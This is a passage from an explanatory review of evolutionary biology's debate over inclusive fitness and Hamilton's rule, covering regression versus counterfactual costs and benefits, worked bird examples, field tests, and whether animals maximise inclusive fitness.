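Finally, Liao and colleagues asked how hard eusociality is to evolve when workers are less wasteful. In the 2010 example the first worker contributes nothing, and daughters may go on joining colonies that already have all the help they can use. Each change below is to that example, with r = 1:

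| Assumption | Queen's birth rate at which eusociality evolves | Multiple of the solitary rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4 | 8 |
| Daughters stay only while the colony is small | 3 | 6 |
| First worker gives half the benefit of two | 1.5 | 3 |

A single worker probably does help in nature, since one wasp can guard the nest while the other looks for food. Liao and colleagues cited field studies in which the first helpers increased a colony's success. They didn't claim to know which version of the model describes real insects, but they thought evolution usually happens under the conditions that make it easier.

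### Nowak and Allen's answer

Nowak and Allen replied that the 2010 paper had been misread. It had compared thousands of solitary species with the same relatedness, all with mothers that feed their young at the nest. A few became eusocial and most didn't, so they argued that something other than relatedness must explain the difference. They said the remark about robots had only contrasted a mother and daughter who stay together with independent animals who come together.

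Nowak and Allen also thought the mixing of young was unrealistic. If it means that mothers lay eggs in one another's nests, then at r below one half most mothers mainly raise other females' young. A review that Liao and colleagues cited reported far lower rates in three species: about 2%, 7% and 0 to 15% of eggs. If it means that grown daughters move to new nests, the move is pointless in the solitary ancestor, because all the daughters then leave those nests too. Nowak and Allen would have preferred a model in which queens mate once or several times.

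This is a fair criticism of the biology, but it doesn't change what the model implies about relatedness. Nowak and Allen explained its result "without recourse to 'relatedness'" by pointing out that mixing gives solitary mothers helpful daughters and eusocial mothers unhelpful ones. But this explanation describes low relatedness, which means that help often goes to queens without the allele for helping.

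They also noted that eusociality evolved at zero relatedness under queen control, so relatedness is neither necessary nor sufficient. Inclusive fitness theory predicts that result, because a queen who forces unrelated young to work gains offspring, and the young's lost reproduction doesn't count towards her inclusive fitness. But the result does mean that relatedness is necessary only when daughters control their own behaviour. Liao and colleagues had argued that daughters probably did so at the start, since queen control would have let colonies form from unrelated young, and Hughes's family tree shows no such origins.

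Nowak and Allen correctly pointed out that the 2010 supplement already contained the minimum condition for eusociality to evolve, B − 2D > 2(B₀ − D₀), and that none of the new figures fell below it. The two groups did not disagree about the mathematics on this point. The 2010 paper had stressed an example in which colony life needs an eightfold gain, although its supplement allowed colony life to evolve with far less.

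In *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?*, Queller, Rong and Liao (2015) applied the argument about constant relatedness to birth and death rates. If a factor that doesn't vary can't be a cause, they argued, then holding those rates constant would show that they aren't causes either. They invited Nowak and Allen either to say plainly that high relatedness is crucial or to describe a reasonable way of lowering it that doesn't make eusociality harder to evolve.

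The two groups were partly answering different questions. If most ancestral wasps mated once, as Olejarz and colleagues believe, relatedness was high in nearly all species and can't explain why so few formed colonies. Single mating could still have been a requirement, as Boomsma's hypothesis holds, with ecology determining which of the species that met it formed colonies.

### Whether one mate was necessary

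Biologists still disagree about how much single mating matters in theory. Nonacs (2011), in *Monogamy and high relatedness do not preferentially favor the evolution of cooperation*, simulated families in which a rare helping allele appears. Under a wide range of conditions, the allele spread faster when mothers mated with several males, because a more varied brood is more likely to include at least one helper. Olejarz and colleagues modeled alleles that made workers either fully sterile or fully fertile, and found no consistent effect of single mating on the evolution of sterile workers. Davies and Gardner (2018), in *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies*, added alleles with intermediate effects and looked for stable populations in which workers are partly sterile. They found that single mating does promote sterility.

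Measurements from living insects may narrow the range of plausible answers. *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality*, from 2025, combines a model with data on the paper wasp *Polistes gallicus*. In the model, eusociality can evolve even if mothers mate two or three times, as long as colonies grow fast enough. At the growth rate observed in the wasps, it could evolve only if mothers mated once and daughters helped for enough of the early season. The study measures the benefit of helping instead of assuming it, though one living species is a weak guide to ancestors that lived many millions of years ago.

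Mothers may also lower c in Hamilton's rule by underfeeding their daughters, because a stunted daughter has less to lose by staying. A model by Rees-Baylis and colleagues suggests that helping could then evolve even when siblings are less closely related. Boomsma (2025), in *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera*, objected that they had modelled situations that never occurred in nature. He wrote that no study has found multiple mating to be more than "a fringe phenomenon" in the bees and wasps with the simplest colonies.

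## 2013 to 2025: Whether a rule that always holds explains anything

In the colony models, the modelers chose the birth and death rates, so they knew what a worker's help was worth. A biologist watching a real population doesn't know this in advance. The regression form of Hamilton's rule estimates b and c by fitting an equation to the population's records, and rb − c then always has the right sign. Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson had said in 2011 that a rule of this kind explains nothing. In 2013, Nowak and Wilson made the point again with the mathematician Benjamin Allen, using hypothetical animals to illustrate it.

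### A bird that follows successful birds

The best known example is the "hanger-on", which Allen, Nowak and Wilson (2013) used in *Limitations of inclusive fitness* to show how the fitted numbers can be misleading. A hanger-on seeks out individuals with many offspring and stays with them, without affecting anyone's reproduction. Something like this probably happens in nature, for example when a bird joins the nest of a successful pair in the hope of inheriting it.

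To put numbers on the example, suppose there are eight birds. Four have good territories and raise four offspring each, and four have poor territories and raise two each. One bird in each group is a hanger-on. Each hanger-on pairs up with a bird that has a good territory and is not a hanger-on, and the other four birds pair up among themselves.

| Birds | Offspring | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Hangers-on | 4, 2 | 3 |
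| Partners of hangers-on | 4, 4 | 4 |
| Birds in the other pairs | 4, 2, 2, 2 | 2.5 |

The biologist fits the same equation as before, w = a − c × g + b × g′ + e, where g is 1 for a hanger-on and g′ is 1 for a bird whose partner is one. With three averages and three unknowns, the fit matches the averages exactly. Birds outside these partnerships average 2.5 offspring, so a is 2.5. Having a hanger-on as a partner is associated with 1.5 more offspring, so b is 1.5. Being a hanger-on is associated with 0.5 more, so c is −0.5. Biologists often classify social behaviours by the signs of b and c, and a positive b with a negative c indicates mutually beneficial cooperation. This classifies a bird that does nothing as a helper, because the equation doesn't account for the fact that the partner's success came first and attracted the hanger-on.

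The rule still predicts the direction of selection correctly. Hangers-on never pair with each other, whereas a third of the other birds have a hanger-on as a partner, so r is 0 − ⅓ = −⅓. Then rb = −0.5, which equals c, so the rule predicts no selection for or against the allele. Hangers-on and the other birds do in fact both average three offspring.

Allen and colleagues described two more animals of this kind. A "jealous" individual attacks successful ones at some cost to itself, and a "nurse" makes costly efforts to help individuals that are doing badly. The offspring numbers below are theirs, and the fitted values assume that every other individual in the population has one offspring:

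| | Jealous attacker | Nurse |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner's offspring** | Falls from 5 to 4 | Rises from 0 to 0.5 |
| **Actor's offspring** | Falls from 1 to 0 | Falls from 1 to 0.5 |
| **Fitted b** | 4 − 1 = 3 | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 |
| **Fitted c** | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| **Usual reading** | Costly help | Spite |

Both readings are backwards. The fit compares the partner with the rest of the population, but it should compare the partner with how it would have done if the actor had left it alone. The victim of an attack still does better than most, so the attack appears to be a benefit.

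Not all the defenders had claimed that the regression reveals causes. *The genetical theory of kin selection*, a 2011 paper by Gardner, West and Wild, was one of the main targets, and Allen and colleagues acknowledged that it claimed only that the method is a useful conceptual aid. They objected that the words biologists attach to the fitted numbers, such as altruism and spite, are still causal. In a 2015 paper on regression and inclusive fitness, François Rousset defended reading −c and b as the expected effects on a bird's fitness of a change in its own alleles and in its partner's. That fairly describes what the fit returns, but in the hanger-on's case the "effect" of the partner's allele is a difference between two groups of birds, and nobody could produce it by changing the allele in one of them. Hamilton's original costs and benefits were explicitly causal, as *The causal meaning of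 Hamilton's rule* points out, but those in the general rule aren't automatically causal.

### Getting the answer from the answer

Allen and colleagues also denied that the general rule predicts anything. Fitting b and c requires knowing how many offspring each individual had and which individuals carry the allele, and anyone who knows that can already work out whether the allele spread. Nowak, McAvoy and colleagues (2017) made this their central argument in *The general form of Hamilton’s rule makes no predictions*. They wrote that the values of b and c depend on the change in the trait's average and therefore cannot predict it.

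The dependence is easy to see for birds in pairs. Let S be the slope when one plots offspring against a bird's own allele and ignores its partner. This is simply how many more offspring carriers have than non-carriers, so its sign says whether selection favours the allele. Let T be the slope when one plots offspring against the partner's allele alone. The best-fitting values are then

b = (T − rS) ÷ (1 − r²)

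c = (rT − S) ÷ (1 − r²)

In the population with the hangers-on, S is 0, T is 4 − 2⅔ = 1⅓ and r is −⅓, which gives b = 1.5 and c = −0.5 as before. When the biologist works out rb − c from these formulas, everything cancels except S, which was an input to the calculation.

Nowak went further in the abstract of a talk, *Hamilton's rule makes no prediction and cannot be tested empirically*. He said that the general rule isn't specifically about biology, since it is a relationship among regression slopes that holds for any suitable set of data, and that no observation could therefore contradict it.

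The fitted values also don't carry over to new conditions. Allen and colleagues cited a 2010 experiment with *E. coli* in which some bacteria made a substance that the population needed to resist an antibiotic. The experimenters concluded that someone who had measured all three quantities for one mixture of producers and non-producers couldn't predict what would happen if the population's structure or the bacteria's biochemistry changed.

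Birch conceded that the general rule makes no predictions. He compared it to the statement that a candidate wins a US presidential election if and only if the candidate wins more than 269 votes in the electoral college. A state-by-state breakdown implies the national result without predicting or causing it. Predictions, he wrote, come from other versions of the rule that assume more, especially the approximate version, which most of the sex ratio work relies on. The 2017 argument therefore doesn't undermine Wild and West's 2026 claim that inclusive fitness has produced testable predictions about sex allocation, parasite virulence and begging by chicks, but it does mean that the general rule can't be credited with those predictions.

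### Sorting explanations

Birch thought the general rule worth keeping for another purpose, as what he called an organizing framework. Every explanation of why a social trait spread makes some commitment about its costs, its benefits and the relatedness of those involved. The rule shows that these commitments can combine in only a few ways:

| Kind of explanation | rb | c | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
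| Indirect | Positive | Zero or positive | A bird loses offspring by helping its sister, who gains more |
| Direct | Zero or negative | Negative | A bird helps a stranger that later returns the favour |
| Both | Positive | Negative | A bird helps its sister and also inherits her nest |
| Not selection on individuals | Not greater than c | Any | Chance, mutation, or an allele that gets into more than its share of eggs |

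If a trait lowers its bearer's reproduction and spreads anyway, the only explanations the table allows are indirect benefits or a process other than selection. Birch admitted that this is obvious to anyone who knows the rule, but thought it far from obvious otherwise. The table also raises the question of why r is positive when it is. Among other causes, r can be positive because animals recognize their kin, offspring settle near their parents, individuals prefer the same habitat, or genes move between microbes. The cause matters because it can affect whether a social trait is stable.

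On this view, the table gives the correct result for the hanger-on. Since rb equals c, any increase in the allele must be due to something other than selection. Birch concluded that the example doesn't show that the rule puts an explanation in the wrong place.

Suppose the example is changed so that there are twelve birds, of which eight successful ones raise four offspring each and four unsuccessful ones raise two. Six of the birds are hangers-on, which often join successful relatives. Two pairs consist of successful hangers-on, and two pairs consist of an unsuccessful hanger-on and a successful bird of the other type. The remaining four birds, two successful and two unsuccessful, pair up among themselves. Hangers-on and others have equal broods on average, and the fit gives r = ⅓, b = 1.5 and c = 0.5. Now let each hanger-on inherit part of its partner's territory and raise an extra 0.2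 offspring there. The fitted c drops to 0.3, rb is still 0.5, and the allele spreads. Because b and c are both positive, the table classifies the case as indirect, like that of a bird that sacrifices offspring for its sister. But no bird has helped another, and the allele spreads because of what its bearers gain for themselves.

Birch warns against treating b and c as measures of causal influence. But the sorting depends on their signs, so it is reliable only where the fitted signs match the real effects. Biologists have to establish that match separately, and they usually can, because they observe what the animals do.

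Birch also defends the general rule by comparing it with the main rival framework, multilevel selection, which divides selection into a part between groups and a part within them. Price's version of multilevel selection applies only to populations made up of distinct social groups, whereas the general rule applies whatever the population's structure.

### Two ways to measure a cost

If b and c measured the difference an action makes, both the attacker and the nurse would be described correctly. Van Veelen (2018), in *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?*, calls this the counterfactual method. With everyone else's behaviour unchanged, the cost of helping is a bird's fitness if it doesn't help minus its fitness if it does, and the benefit is the difference its help makes to its partner's fitness. He argued that much of the disagreement over how generally the rule holds comes from people using one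 method or the other without saying which.

With counterfactual costs and benefits, the rule can be wrong. One of van Veelen's examples is a game with these numbers of offspring:

| | Partner helps | Partner does not help |
|---|---|---|
| **Bird helps** | 3 | 1.9 |
| **Bird does not help** | 4.9 | 2 |

Suppose that r is ¾ and everybody helps. A bird that stopped helping would have 4.9 offspring instead of 3, so c is 1.9. Its partner would drop from 3 to 1.9, so b is 1.1. Then rb is about 0.8, well below c, so under the rule helping should decline.

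Helping doesn't decline. When the allele for not helping is rare and partners are related by r = ¾, a non-helper's partner is also a non-helper three quarters of the time. Non-helpers therefore average ¾ × 2 + ¼ × 4.9 = 2.725 offspring, while helpers have 3. Counterfactual cost is calculated by changing one bird's behaviour while its partner goes on helping, but relatives tend to change together. This makes no difference when the effects of helping simply add up. Here it does, because help is worth 2.9 offspring to a partner that doesn't help and only 1.1 to one that does.

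Such a violation can persist, because the population stays where it is. If helpers achieve more together than the sum of their separate efforts, violations are usually temporary. In another of van Veelen's games, two helpers have 3 offspring each, a lone helper has 0.1 and its partner 3.1, and two non-helpers have 2 each. If r is 0.7 and helping is rare, then c = 1.9 and b = 1.1, so by the rule helping can't spread. But it does spread, because helpers average 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 2.13 offspring, more than the non-helpers' 2. As helpers become common, b rises to 2.9 and c falls to 0.1, so the rule correctly predicts that helping spreads, and a biologist who measured b and c only then would find no violation.

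The regression method can't produce violations of either kind, but it is ambiguous. If both siblings and cousins affect a bird's brood, one can fit an equation with siblings only or with both. The two equations give different costs and benefits, but each yields a Hamilton's rule that always holds. Choosing between them requires a statistical reason to prefer one, and van Veelen noted that the same reason might favour a nonlinear equation.

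### Squirrels, robots and twelve field studies

Researchers disagree about how much evidence there is for Hamilton's rule. The Molecular Ecologist's 2015 post *how not to review papers on inclusive fitness* called it scarce. It reported Peter Nonacs and Miriam Richards's view that reviewers never agree on the correct way to test the rule, so nothing gets published, and that researchers don't always assess both costs and benefits. *Quantitative genetic versions of Hamilton's rule with empirical applications* describes the rule's costs and benefits as underexplored in natural populations. Andrew Bourke, however, wrote in a 2014 review that studies measuring relatedness, cost and benefit together are not rare.

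Red squirrels are one of the clearest cases. They live alone on territories they defend, so helping is unusual. In nineteen years of records from a Yukon population, Gorrell and colleagues (2010) found five females that had each adopted an orphaned pup, always a relative. They defined the cost (c) as how much an extra pup lowers the survival of the female's own litter, which is more in larger litters, and the benefit (b) as how much adoption raises the orphan's chance of surviving. Females adopted when rb was greater than c and didn't when it was less.

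These are counterfactual costs and benefits, estimated separately from the adoptions, so the result could have come out otherwise. But the orphans had no choice to make, so their behaviour could not combine with the adopters' to produce synergy, and the rule could not have failed in the way it does in van Veelen's games. The squirrels could still have behaved against the interests of their genes. The study is therefore better evidence about squirrels than about the rule, and it covers only five adoptions.

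Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) used simulated robots, so they could set relatedness, costs and benefits themselves. The robots foraged in groups, and a robot that brought food home could keep the reward or share it with the rest of its group. Small neural networks controlled the robots and evolved for 500 generations. The experimenters tested 25 combinations of five levels of relatedness (r) and five ratios of cost to benefit (c/b). Sharing evolved when r was greater than c/b and not when it was smaller.

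The robot experiment tested the special version of the rule, in which b and c are fixed in advance. The rule could have failed, because a mutation in a neural network can change a robot's behaviour drastically, and the 2010 paper had named weak selection as one of the conditions that inclusive fitness needs. The experiment revealed little about synergy, because the rewards were designed to simply add up.

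Bourke's review covered twelve explicit tests, in animals including bee-eaters, wild turkeys, carpenter bees and salamanders that sometimes eat their broodmates. Most agreed with the rule and four appeared to violate it. Van Veelen objected that these studies test neither version of the rule. They generally estimate the cost and benefit of an existing behaviour with a linear regression, then check whether rb is greater than c. The regression version would hold whatever the animals did, and the counterfactual version could fail only where effects aren't additive, which a linear regression can't detect.

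If the regression version never fails, the four violations need an explanation. Van Veelen mainly suspects the estimates of relatedness. The rule is guaranteed to hold only when r is calculated from the same measurements of cooperation as b and c, but r estimated from DNA also reflects many other genes. In a small sample, the two values of r can differ enough to make the rule appear to fail.

He is right about what the studies test, but they are still useful. They measure how many offspring a helper gives up and how many more its relatives raise as a result. Biologists need those numbers to decide whether kinship accounts for the helping, even if nobody should doubt the arithmetic that combines them.

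Van Veelen considered an experiment by Smith, Van Dyken and Zee (2010) on *Myxococcus xanthus*, a bacterium that forms spores, the closest thing to a proper test. They measured how well cooperating and cheating strains did in different mixtures and fitted curves instead of straight lines. But they chose the mixtures, so we can't tell from the experiment which ones occur naturally. He advised looking next at species in which helpers and non-helpers coexist as distinct types, because their coexistence can be a sign that help does less good the more of it there is. Where individuals differ only slightly in how much they help, the effects are nearly additive and a violation is unlikely.

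### A rule for every model

Nobody disputes that the regression form is always correct, but van Veelen showed in a 2025 paper that other rules share this advantage. The derivation from the Price equation works for any fitted equation that contains a constant and a term for the individual's own genes. Each choice of other terms to add produces its own rule, equally general and correct.

The added terms have the form gᵏ × g′ˡ, with g for the bird and g′ for its partner as before. The exponents k and l are whole numbers, and each term has its own coefficient b₍ₖ,ₗ₎. The allele spreads when

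sum of r₍ₖ,ₗ₎ × b₍ₖ,ₗ₎ > c

where r₍ₖ,ₗ₎ is the covariance of g with gᵏ × g′ˡ, divided by the variance of g. Familiar rules are special cases:

| Added terms | Resulting rule | Suits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 > c | Traits that affect only their bearer |
| g′ | rb > c | Social traits whose effects add up |
| g′ and g × g′ | rb + sd > c | Social traits with synergy |

The last of these is Queller's rule from 1985, where s is the same quantity as before, r + (1 − r)p, and p is the allele's frequency. A further term can also describe traits that aren't social. Suppose that birds with one copy of an allele raise three offspring, and birds with none or two raise two. Adding g² to the equation gives coefficients of 4 for g and −4 for g². With random mating, the rule becomes 4 − 4 × (½ + p) > 0, so the allele spreads when its frequency is below one half and declines when it is above.

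The argument about which rule to use is easiest to follow in the middle row of the table. Suppose that helping costs one offspring and gives the partner three. A biologist could ignore partners and use the rule in the top row, 0 > c. Among full sisters, helpers would have half an offspring more than non-helpers, so the fitted c would be −0.5. Among half-sisters, they would have a quarter of an offspring less, so c would be 0.25. The rule gives the correct direction of selection in both cases, but biologists reject it because c then includes the effect of who meets whom and no longer measures the cost of helping. With a term for the partner, b is 3 and c is 1 in both populations, and only r changes.

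Van Veelen argues that anyone who accepts this argument for Hamilton's rule must also accept it against the rule when there is synergy. In that case, as in the game with d = −1, the fitted b and c change as helpers become more common, while the coefficients in Queller's rule stay constant. He advises using the equation that matches how the trait actually affects fitness, and he treats constant coefficients as a sign of having found it. He attributes changing coefficients to fitting the wrong equation, whereas defenders of Hamilton's rule had often attributed them to "dynamic insufficiency", meaning that the Price equation covers one generation and lacks the information to go further.

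This is a better reply to the hanger-on example than appealing to the rule's generality. If the number of hangers-on among the original eight birds rises from two to four, and each still finds a successful partner, the fitted b changes from 1.5 to 2 and c from −0.5 to 0. These changes suggest that the equation is wrong, but they don't show what the birds are doing. They show up only if someone observes the population at more than one frequency of hangers-on. Adding terms for the birds' genes would not stop b and c from changing, because the missing information is about territories.

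Defenders had not ruled out extra terms. *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* mentions them as one way to handle non-additive effects; another is to keep b and c unchanged and replace r with a more complicated measure of relatedness. Van Veelen opposed the insistence that everything must fit into rb > c.

### What the reviewers said

The journal *eLife*, which publishes reviews and ratings with each paper, rated van Veelen's paper "landmark" for significance, its highest grade, and "compelling" for strength of evidence, its second highest. One reviewer thought the paper "may be a big step towards reconciliation in the inclusive fitness wars", since van Veelen had been one of the theory's harshest critics and was now proposing a version of it. In his published reply, van Veelen welcomed the possible reconciliation but disputed this description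 of himself, listing earlier papers in which he had worked out when the classical rule does hold.

Neither of the first two reviewers found the idea entirely new, since Queller and others had already added terms to the rule. The paper's contribution was to do it systematically. The second reviewer also objected to the name "Generalized Price equation", because the original equation applies wherever the new one does. Van Veelen agreed that the name was imperfect but kept it for lack of a better one. A third reviewer also questioned the claim of generality. The second sided with van Veelen, because van Veelen had said from the beginning that the old rule already covers every case and that his version is general in that it allows many different equations.

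The more serious doubt was practical. The first reviewer expected most theorists to keep building models as they always had, without splitting the results into separate terms. Field biologists would have even more trouble, since they can seldom estimate the three quantities in the ordinary rule. They usually test kin selection indirectly, by asking whether species or populations with higher relatedness cooperate more, and that comparison can't show whether the effects are additive.

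Van Veelen conceded that such comparisons may not be much affected, because higher relatedness leads to more cooperation under a wide range of circumstances, but he thought them a bit unambitious. He called the twelve tests in Bourke's review a waste of research time and blamed theorists, writing that "we have failed our empiricists". In his view, the question of whether Hamilton's rule holds has no empirical content. He wanted biologists to ask instead how fitness depends on behaviour in a particular species, and to let the answer determine which rule applies.

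## 2013 to 2020: Whether individuals maximize inclusive fitness

Van Veelen and his critics were arguing about which alleles spread, but biologists who study animal behaviour watch whole animals and seldom know which alleles those animals carry. They therefore assume that each animal acts as if it were maximizing its inclusive fitness, as Hamilton suggested in 1964 and as the 137 authors repeated in 2011. Paternotte (2020) thinks this is the most widely believed maximization claim in evolutionary theory. Between 2013 and 2020, several theorists tried to work out when it is true.

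The claim that individuals maximize inclusive fitness doesn't follow from Hamilton's rule, even in the regression form that always holds. Okasha and Martens explain why we can't use the rule to say that birds act as if maximizing rb − c, with the fitted values of b and c. In the earlier game with synergy, the fitted values change as helping becomes more common, so rb − c is positive when 10% of birds help and negative when 60% do. A goal that changes with allele frequencies is no use for prediction, because one has to know what selection is doing before one can say what the goal is. Okasha and Martens therefore let a goal depend only on the payoffs of the game and, if it stays constant as the population evolves, on relatedness.

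Such a goal is easy to find when the effects of helping are additive. Helping then changes a bird's own brood by −c and its partner's by b, whatever the partner does. A bird that tries to maximize its own offspring plus r times its partner's gains rb − c by helping, so it helps exactly when selection favours helping.

This player counts its partner's whole brood, including offspring it did nothing to produce, which is the kind of double counting that Grafen corrected in 1982. The double counting does no harm here, because the player chooses between two actions towards the same partner, and the offspring it can't influence are the same either way. It misleads people when they compare totals for birds with different partners.

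Okasha and Martens add that other quantities pass the same test, because changing the player's goal does not change its choices if the differences in value between its options stay the same. Even in this simplest case, inclusive fitness is one of several quantities that birds act as if they were maximizing.

### Grafen's proof

Grafen (2006), in *Optimization of inclusive fitness*, tried to prove the claim about organisms directly, as he had already done in 2002 for traits that affect only their bearers. He thought many biologists had misunderstood maximizing fitness to mean that a population's average fitness rises to a peak, which it need not do. He instead borrowed the "optimization program" from economics, which specifies the actions open to a decision-taker, the situations it may face, and a quantity to maximize on average.

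In his example, an animal can eat, for a payoff of 1.05, or hide, for a payoff of 0.9. If a predator is near, an animal that eats has a one in five chance of dying, which lowers its average payoff to 0.84. The animal can't see the predator, but it can hear the reeds rustle. Suppose, for illustration, that the predator is near half the time, and that the rustling is loud 80% of the time when it is near and 20% of the time when it isn't. A deaf animal does best by always eating, for an average of 0.945. An animal that can hear does best by hiding when the rustling is loud and eating when it is quiet, for an average of 0.954. It behaves as though it knew the probabilities and revised them correctly on hearing the reeds, although it may only have a habit of freezing at loud noises.

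For social behaviour, the quantity to maximize is inclusive fitness. Grafen starts from the Price equation and rearranges the sum to credit offspring to the individuals that caused them. He then considers a population in which all individuals have the same inclusive fitness, so allele frequencies don't change on average, and in which no other available behaviour would spread if it appeared.

Now suppose one individual changes its behaviour and everyone else's stays the same. Because the effects of behaviour add up and depend only on the actor, nobody else's inclusive fitness changes. If the individual's genes make up a share s of the population's, an allele for the new behaviour found only in that individual changes in frequency in proportion to s × (1 − s) × the gain in the individual's inclusive fitness. The allele would therefore spread if the new behaviour raised the individual's inclusive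 fitness. Since no new behaviour would spread, every individual must already be maximizing its inclusive fitness.

This is a stronger result than Hamilton's rule for a single action, because it covers everything the animal does in every situation. It addresses the difficulty that the spread of one allele for feeding nieces doesn't show that a bird maximizes anything overall. But the argument assumes that effects add up, and that how much good an action does depends on the actor alone and not on the recipient's ability to use the help. It also assumes that the success of a behaviour doesn't depend on how common it is, and that all individuals face the same set of problems when one averages over the situations they meet. Grafen acknowledged that additivity isn't realistic in general, and that nobody had settled how to define inclusive fitness without it.

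Lehmann and Rousset (2019), in *When do individuals maximize their inclusive fitness?*, found Grafen's proof too narrow. In it, an animal's inclusive fitness doesn't depend on what other animals do, so in their reading the proof doesn't cover social interactions in any broad sense. Grafen later conceded, in *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* (Levin and Grafen 2021), that other theorists had neither approved of the proof's technical conditions nor developed them further.

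### What an individual can control

West and Gardner give a less formal argument in *Adaptation and Inclusive Fitness* (2013). An animal can change its inclusive fitness by changing its own behaviour, but its number of offspring also depends on what its neighbours do, as in the earlier example of the pairs of sisters.

*Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* makes the same point with a comparison. An animal can have a tendency to join groups, but it can't be designed to be a member of a group of four, because that depends on whether three others turn up. Levin and Grafen think offspring number is a flawed goal for the same reason. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* also identifies control as the main conceptual advantage of inclusive fitness, which usually gives the same predictions as counting offspring.

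The argument is convincing if fitness effects are additive. With synergy, the benefit of a bird's help depends on whether its partner also helps, which the bird cannot control. Inclusive fitness then has a milder form of the defect that West and Gardner found in offspring number.

### A bird that helps some of the time

The synergy game makes it possible to check whether birds maximize inclusive fitness when effects don't add up. Partners have a relatedness of ¼. Helping costs one offspring and gives the partner six, and if both help, each loses one more. Suppose that two players each try to maximize their own brood plus a quarter of their partner's. They value the four outcomes as follows:

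| | Partner helps | Partner does not help |
|---|---|---|
| **Player helps** | 6 + ¼ × 6 = 7.5 | 1 + ¼ × 8 = 3 |
| **Player does not help** | 8 + ¼ × 1 = 8.25 | 2 + ¼ × 2 = 2.5 |

It is better to help a partner that doesn't help, and better not to help a partner that does. If the partner helps with probability q, helping costs the player 1 + q offspring on average and gives the partner 6 − q. Helping is worthwhile when

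¼ × (6 − q) > 1 + q

which is true when q is less than 0.4. When both players help 40% of the time, neither can do better by changing, and no other plan that both follow has this property.

Selection between two alleles, one for always helping and one for never helping, stops when a third of the birds help, as shown earlier. This differs from the outcome if each bird maximized its inclusive fitness. Okasha and Martens found the same mismatch in their general model and concluded that evolved organisms needn't behave as if maximizing inclusive fitness.

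The result is different if alleles only alter how often a bird helps. Suppose that every bird helps with probability q, and a rare mutation raises this to q + δ, where δ is small. A quarter of the mutants' partners carry the same mutation. On average a mutant then has the following number of extra offspring:

δ × (0.5 − 1.25q) − ¼δ²

If δ is 0.01, the last term is 0.000025 and hardly matters. The first term is positive when q is below 0.4, so mutations for slightly more help spread. Above 0.4, mutations for slightly less help spread. The population therefore moves to 40%, where the two players settled. There, the first term is zero and the last term is a loss for every mutation, large or small. A bird that always helped would have 0.09 fewer offspring than the others, and one that never helped would have 0.04 fewer.

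The mixture of helpers and non-helpers at one third is less secure. Both types average 3.5 offspring there, but a rare bird that helped half the time would average 3.56. When relatives share an allele for always helping, both leave their nests at once and suffer the extra loss every time. When they share an allele for helping half the time, often only one of them is away. So one third is the end point only as long as no allele for occasional helping appears.

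In this game, a player who maximizes inclusive fitness gives weight to its partner's offspring but treats its partner's behaviour as fixed. It therefore ignores a second effect of relatedness, which is that relatives tend to behave alike. In the population with two alleles, only a third of birds help, but a helper's partner helps half the time (¼ + ¾ × ⅓), so helpers incur the extra cost more often than the player expects. If an allele changes behaviour on only one occasion in a hundred, two relatives that carry it will almost never change on the same occasion, and the second effect becomes negligible. The idea that individuals maximize inclusive fitness therefore holds in this game when mutations have small effects on behaviour, but fails when birds can only help always or never.

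Grafen had noticed both halves of this in 1979, in a paper on the hawk-dove game between relatives. Levin and Grafen report that he found inclusive fitness to be a correct guide if animals can play each strategy with some probability. For all-or-nothing strategies he proposed a different payoff. A player gives weight r to what it would get if its partner did the same as itself, and weight 1 − r to what it gets from the partner's actual behaviour. In the synergy game the values are:

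| | Partner helps | Partner does not help |
|---|---|---|
| **Player helps** | 6 | ¼ × 6 + ¾ × 1 = 2.25 |
| **Player does not help** | ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 8 = 6.5 | 2 |

Players with this goal settle on helping a third of the time, the same rate as in the population with two alleles. Okasha and Martens proved that the two rates match for any values of b, c, d and r in their model. They were less sure that the rates would still match with more partners, competition among neighbours, or ordinary two-parent genetics.

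Levin and Grafen objected that Okasha and Martens had never tested inclusive fitness, since Okasha and Martens's formula counts the partner's whole brood. They proposed adding only the difference the player makes to its partner's brood, compared with what would have happened if the player had behaved like the rest of the population. This is closer to Hamilton's definition, but it doesn't change the players' choices. Against a partner that helps, in a population that helps, Levin and Grafen's formula gives 6 for helping and 6.75 for not helping, the same difference of 0.75 as in the first table.

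Levin and Grafen's other proposal restores the view that individuals maximize inclusive fitness. They propose that if two behaviours are possible, then so is any random mixture of them. They argue that animals respond to circumstances, so mutations usually change what an animal does only in rare situations. They admit that part of this is their own intuition. Where the right alleles don't exist, they expect populations to settle close to the inclusive fitness optimum, and the difference between one third and 40% is an error of that kind.

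### Relatives on islands

Okasha and Martens fixed relatedness in advance, but in real populations it depends on who moves where. In 2015, Lehmann, Alger and Weibull studied a model that includes this movement. As Levin and Grafen describe it, the model has infinitely many groups of the same size, and individuals reproduce asexually. Some offspring leave for other groups while others stay, so neighbours are related. Lehmann, Alger and Weibull looked for strategies that no mutant can invade, and asked what quantity an individual would have to maximize to choose them.

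They found a poor match for an individual's own offspring plus r times its neighbours' offspring, and a much closer one for what they called average personal fitness. This is the number of offspring an individual would have if some of its neighbours behaved as it does, averaged over how many of them are likely to carry the same allele. When only two individuals interact, average personal fitness is the same as Grafen's 1979 payoff.

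Levin and Grafen reply that this is just offspring number under another name, which an individual can't control. The synergy game illustrates their point. If a helper whose partner also helps stopped helping, it would raise eight offspring instead of six. Grafen's payoff gives it only 6.5, on the assumption that its partner might stop too, which no bird can bring about by its own decision. Average personal fitness still better predicts which strategy lasts, although Lehmann and Rousset note that this result relies on weak selection. Levin and Grafen show that inclusive fitness predicts equally well in this model, but only once they allow random mixtures of strategies.

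Lehmann and Rousset explain more generally why the strength of selection matters. Their model allows for classes, such as queens and workers, or males and females. They prove that in a population that no mutant can invade, every class behaves in a way that maximizes an inclusive fitness, however strong selection is. But this is the inclusive fitness of an average carrier of an allele in that class, and one can't calculate it for a particular individual.

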